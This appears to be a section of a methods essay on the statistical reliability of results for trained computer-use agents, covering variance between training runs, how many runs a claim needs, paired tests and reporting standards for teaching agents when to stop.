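Suppose the true gain is 7.7 points, but results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 30 points, similar to the clicks above. The gain is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If results follow a normal distribution and the untrained agent's score is known exactly, a single training run will show a loss about 40% of the time. If two trained agents are compared, both results vary, so the standard deviation of the difference rises to 42 points and the chance of seeing a loss rises to 43%. Sahu and Pandey give a range of 33% to 44%, with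 the lower end from resampling their measured runs and the upper end from a normal distribution. Even a true gain of 20 points would show up as a loss 25% to 34% of the time.

All of this assumes that other studies vary as much as theirs, which is doubtful for this example. The 30 points are for how often an agent takes one action on one kind of screen. The AndroidWorld score is an average over 116 tasks, so good and bad luck on different tasks will partly cancel out. If the luck were independent between tasks, the standard deviation would be about 3 points. It is probably higher, because a bad training run can harm many tasks at once.

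The table shows how much the answer depends on this number, using the same calculation with an exactly known baseline.

| Standard deviation between training runs | Wrong sign, true gain of 7.7 points | Wrong sign, true gain of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 40% | 47% |
| 10 points | 22% | 42% |
| 5 points | 6% | 34% |
| 2 points | under 0.01% | 16% |

The 7.7-point gain also calls for caution because it amounts to about nine more completed tasks, 47 instead of 38. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% interval from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 20. Comparing the agents task by task could narrow that interval. Chen and colleagues' main argument for scoring each step is their agent's advantage over one trained with an outcome reward, which was only four tasks.

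### The study by its own standard

Some of Sahu and Pandey's conclusions are stronger than their evidence. They describe the results on Indeed as bimodal, with about 40% of runs clustered near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. They say a dip test, which checks whether data have more than one peak, rejects a single peak. But the test used only ten runs of one correction, and its p-value of 0.07 misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-cluster model did fit better than a single bell curve, but a single bell curve is a poor fit for any rates spread widely between 0 and 1.

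The data support frequent near-total failure better than they support two distinct clusters. Near-total failure occurred in 3 of 10 runs, and in 7 of 23 when the test included only the frames that most clearly called for the click. Even 7 of 23 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 51%.

Their finding that evaluation adds almost no variance also applies only to repeated tests on the same frames, where the same trained agent gave the same answers twice. Different frames gave different results (first table, fourth row). In a complete task, a small difference early on can change every later screen. In their full-task tests, two identical setups scored five out of five and then zero out of five, until they stopped the server from reloading the model before each attempt.

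Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues found the same instability on OSWorld in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). They ran three open models three times each with random word selection turned off. OpenCUA completed 25.9% of tasks on average, but only 18.0% in all three runs. These figures imply that two runs with the same setup would have different outcomes on roughly 30 to 60 tasks.

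The variance analysis covers only Holo3. When Sahu and Pandey trained Fara-7B on the Indeed click, it scored between 0.71 and 1.00 in every configuration and never collapsed. The 30-point standard deviation may therefore be unusually high even for this kind of correction. The analysis code is public, but other researchers can't easily check this because the replica websites and the system used to train Holo3 are not.

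### How much other agents vary

Several studies that repeated their training found far less variation. *WinDOM* (2026) used three seeds to train a small model to locate elements on a screen, and the best and worst scores differed by at most 0.9 points. *DAGent* (2026), which trains research agents with reinforcement learning, reports standard deviations below 1.6 points across three seeds, and the same one of its two training methods came out ahead with every seed. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs of a coding agent differed by about 1.6 to 2.0 points, and most of the variation on individual benchmarks seemed to come from testing.

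These results don't directly contradict Sahu and Pandey's, because they are averages over whole benchmarks, whereas Sahu and Pandey measured the rate of one action that the agent almost never took before training. WinDOM also varied only the random seed, so its figure leaves out any variation from drawing different data. Three seeds can also agree by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a set of tests for simulated robots, ran 20 seeds and found that small numbers of seeds can understate the variation.

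Other studies found large differences between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the seed made more difference than any change to the data or the training method. That model was also a 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of text through only part of the network. Whether this design makes training less stable is an open question. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models that can choose not to act, which is closer to learning when to stop. In three runs with the same reward, one measure of how far the models' decisions depended on their reasoning was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110.

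Between training runs, it is likely that benchmark averages vary by a few points and that results for a single newly taught behaviour can vary by tens of points. A 7.7-point gain on AndroidWorld therefore probably reflects some real improvement. A single run that seems to teach an agent to stop on one website is much weaker evidence that the training worked.

### How many runs a claim needs

An agent's benchmark score varies from run to run even without any retraining. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and settings. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then went on to "search" for some code in the run that failed and to "check" it in the run that succeeded.

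The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the usual 5% threshold, each version of the agent needs about

runs = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ gain)²

Bjarnason and colleagues' agents typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 9 runs, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36. For training runs with a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a gain of 7.7 points would take about 240 runs.

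Many papers still publish one score per version. *PACT* (2026), from November, reports that its full training method completed 163 of 369 OSWorld tasks, compared with 157 for the closest simpler version. A paired comparison can test a result like this by counting only the tasks on which the two agents differ. If one agent alone succeeds on b tasks and the other alone on c, McNemar's test calculates

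(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

and treats the difference as significant if the result is above 3.84. A lead of six tasks passes only if the agents differed on at most eight tasks overall. If PACT's agents are about as inconsistent as OpenCUA, they would differ on 30 to 60, and the lead would have to be at least 11 to 16 tasks.

Error bars are reliable only if they reflect all the relevant sources of variation. In a simulation in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 17% of the time when they reflected only variation between repeated attempts. Including differences between configurations, such as the app's data and appearance, raised this to 56%. Only intervals that also reflected differences between tasks reached 95%. The simulation tested fixed agents, so error bars for a training method also need to reflect differences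 between training runs.

Choosing which runs to report can also inflate a score. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) warn that results from one seed are misleading, but their reinforcement learning scores average the best two of ten runs. They did this to match how they had selected their imitation baseline, which makes the comparison fairer. The scores still overstate what a developer should expect from one attempt, by about 1.3 standard deviations on average if the results follow a normal distribution.

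### What a convincing report of better stopping should contain

The comparison proposed earlier, between agents that differ only in their stopping examples, needs several training runs of each version, each on a fresh batch of data. Every run should be reported, including the failures. Five runs are usually enough to show that training can teach an agent to issue `done()` when it previously never did, but comparing two methods that both work takes many more. On Fiverr, the rate of correct stops has a standard deviation of about 0.22 across runs, so detecting a 10-point difference would take about 75 runs per method.

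The test screens should come from separate attempts, and the report should give the rates of correct and premature stops separately. Even a low rate of premature stops can ruin a long task, so measuring that rate requires a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, the agent would have to continue correctly on all of about 300 independent screens where the task is unfinished.

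Developers should then test the agents on complete tasks to see whether better stopping helps the user. Each trained agent should attempt every task several times, and a verifier not used in training should grade the results. Developers should publish the outcome of each attempt so that others can make paired comparisons, with uncertainty intervals that account for variation between attempts, tasks and training runs. They should also state how they chose the number of runs and which version of the agent to test, and whether they made those choices before seeing the results.
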